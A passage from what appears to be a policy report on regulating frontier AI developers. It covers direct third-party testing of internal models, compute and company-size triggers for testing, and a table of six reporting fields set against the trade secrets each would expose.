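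### Direct tests of internal models

Only a direct test can show that a particular model performs a dangerous task. Anthropic's framework would require covered companies to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours.

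Testing comes late, however. A model's abilities are hardest to establish while it is still training, and staff may start to use it before outsiders finish testing it. Good tests take a lot of work. Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had the necessary expertise, and Anthropic's framework still describes the market for independent evaluation as immature. Giving outsiders access to a powerful model also creates another way to steal or misuse it.

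Ball and Ramakrishnan object to triggers based on dangerous properties because developers who must test only models already known to be dangerous have a reason not to look. A regulator can largely avoid this problem by using compute or company size to decide who must test, and the test results to decide what happens next. Developers might still test half-heartedly to avoid a bad result, so outside testers need enough time and access to repeat the work.

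A regulator can combine these methods, using company size to decide who reports, compute and forecasts to decide when to examine a model, and tests as the evidence for any restriction.

### Six fields that would improve a filing

Better reporting would make the estimate more useful at every stage, but it would also reveal more of what developers want to keep secret.

| Field | Uncertainty it reduces | Trade secret it exposes |
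|---|---|---|
| Compute for each stage, including teacher models and abandoned branches | What the total covers | How the developer divides its budget between kinds of training |
| Small runs with the old and new recipes, at several sizes | How far the developer's methods are ahead of the public trend | The size of its advantage, though not the method |
| Subjects of the training data and of the reinforcement learning problems | Whether the model trained for a dangerous skill | Its data sources and planned products |
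| Scores on relevant tests at several inference budgets, with in-house tools | What staff can get the model to do | The strength of an unannounced model and its tools |
| In-house permissions and number of copies running | Which developer to examine first | How the company automates its own research |
| Forecasts made before the run, with the results | Whether the model surprised its developer | Its plans and its ability to predict training results |

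A regulator often does not need to know a developer's trade secrets. An auditor could confirm that a new recipe needs a quarter of the compute of the old one without describing either recipe. Anthropic's framework would let developers remove trade secrets from public reports if they note what kind of information they removed. The evaluator would see the full version but could not disclose details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Heim and Koessler warn that publishing even results without technical details may reveal a company's progress and push its rivals to move faster.

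The small runs would narrow the general estimate most, because algorithmic efficiency is its largest source of error. A regulator worried about a particular skill should ask for the test scores first.
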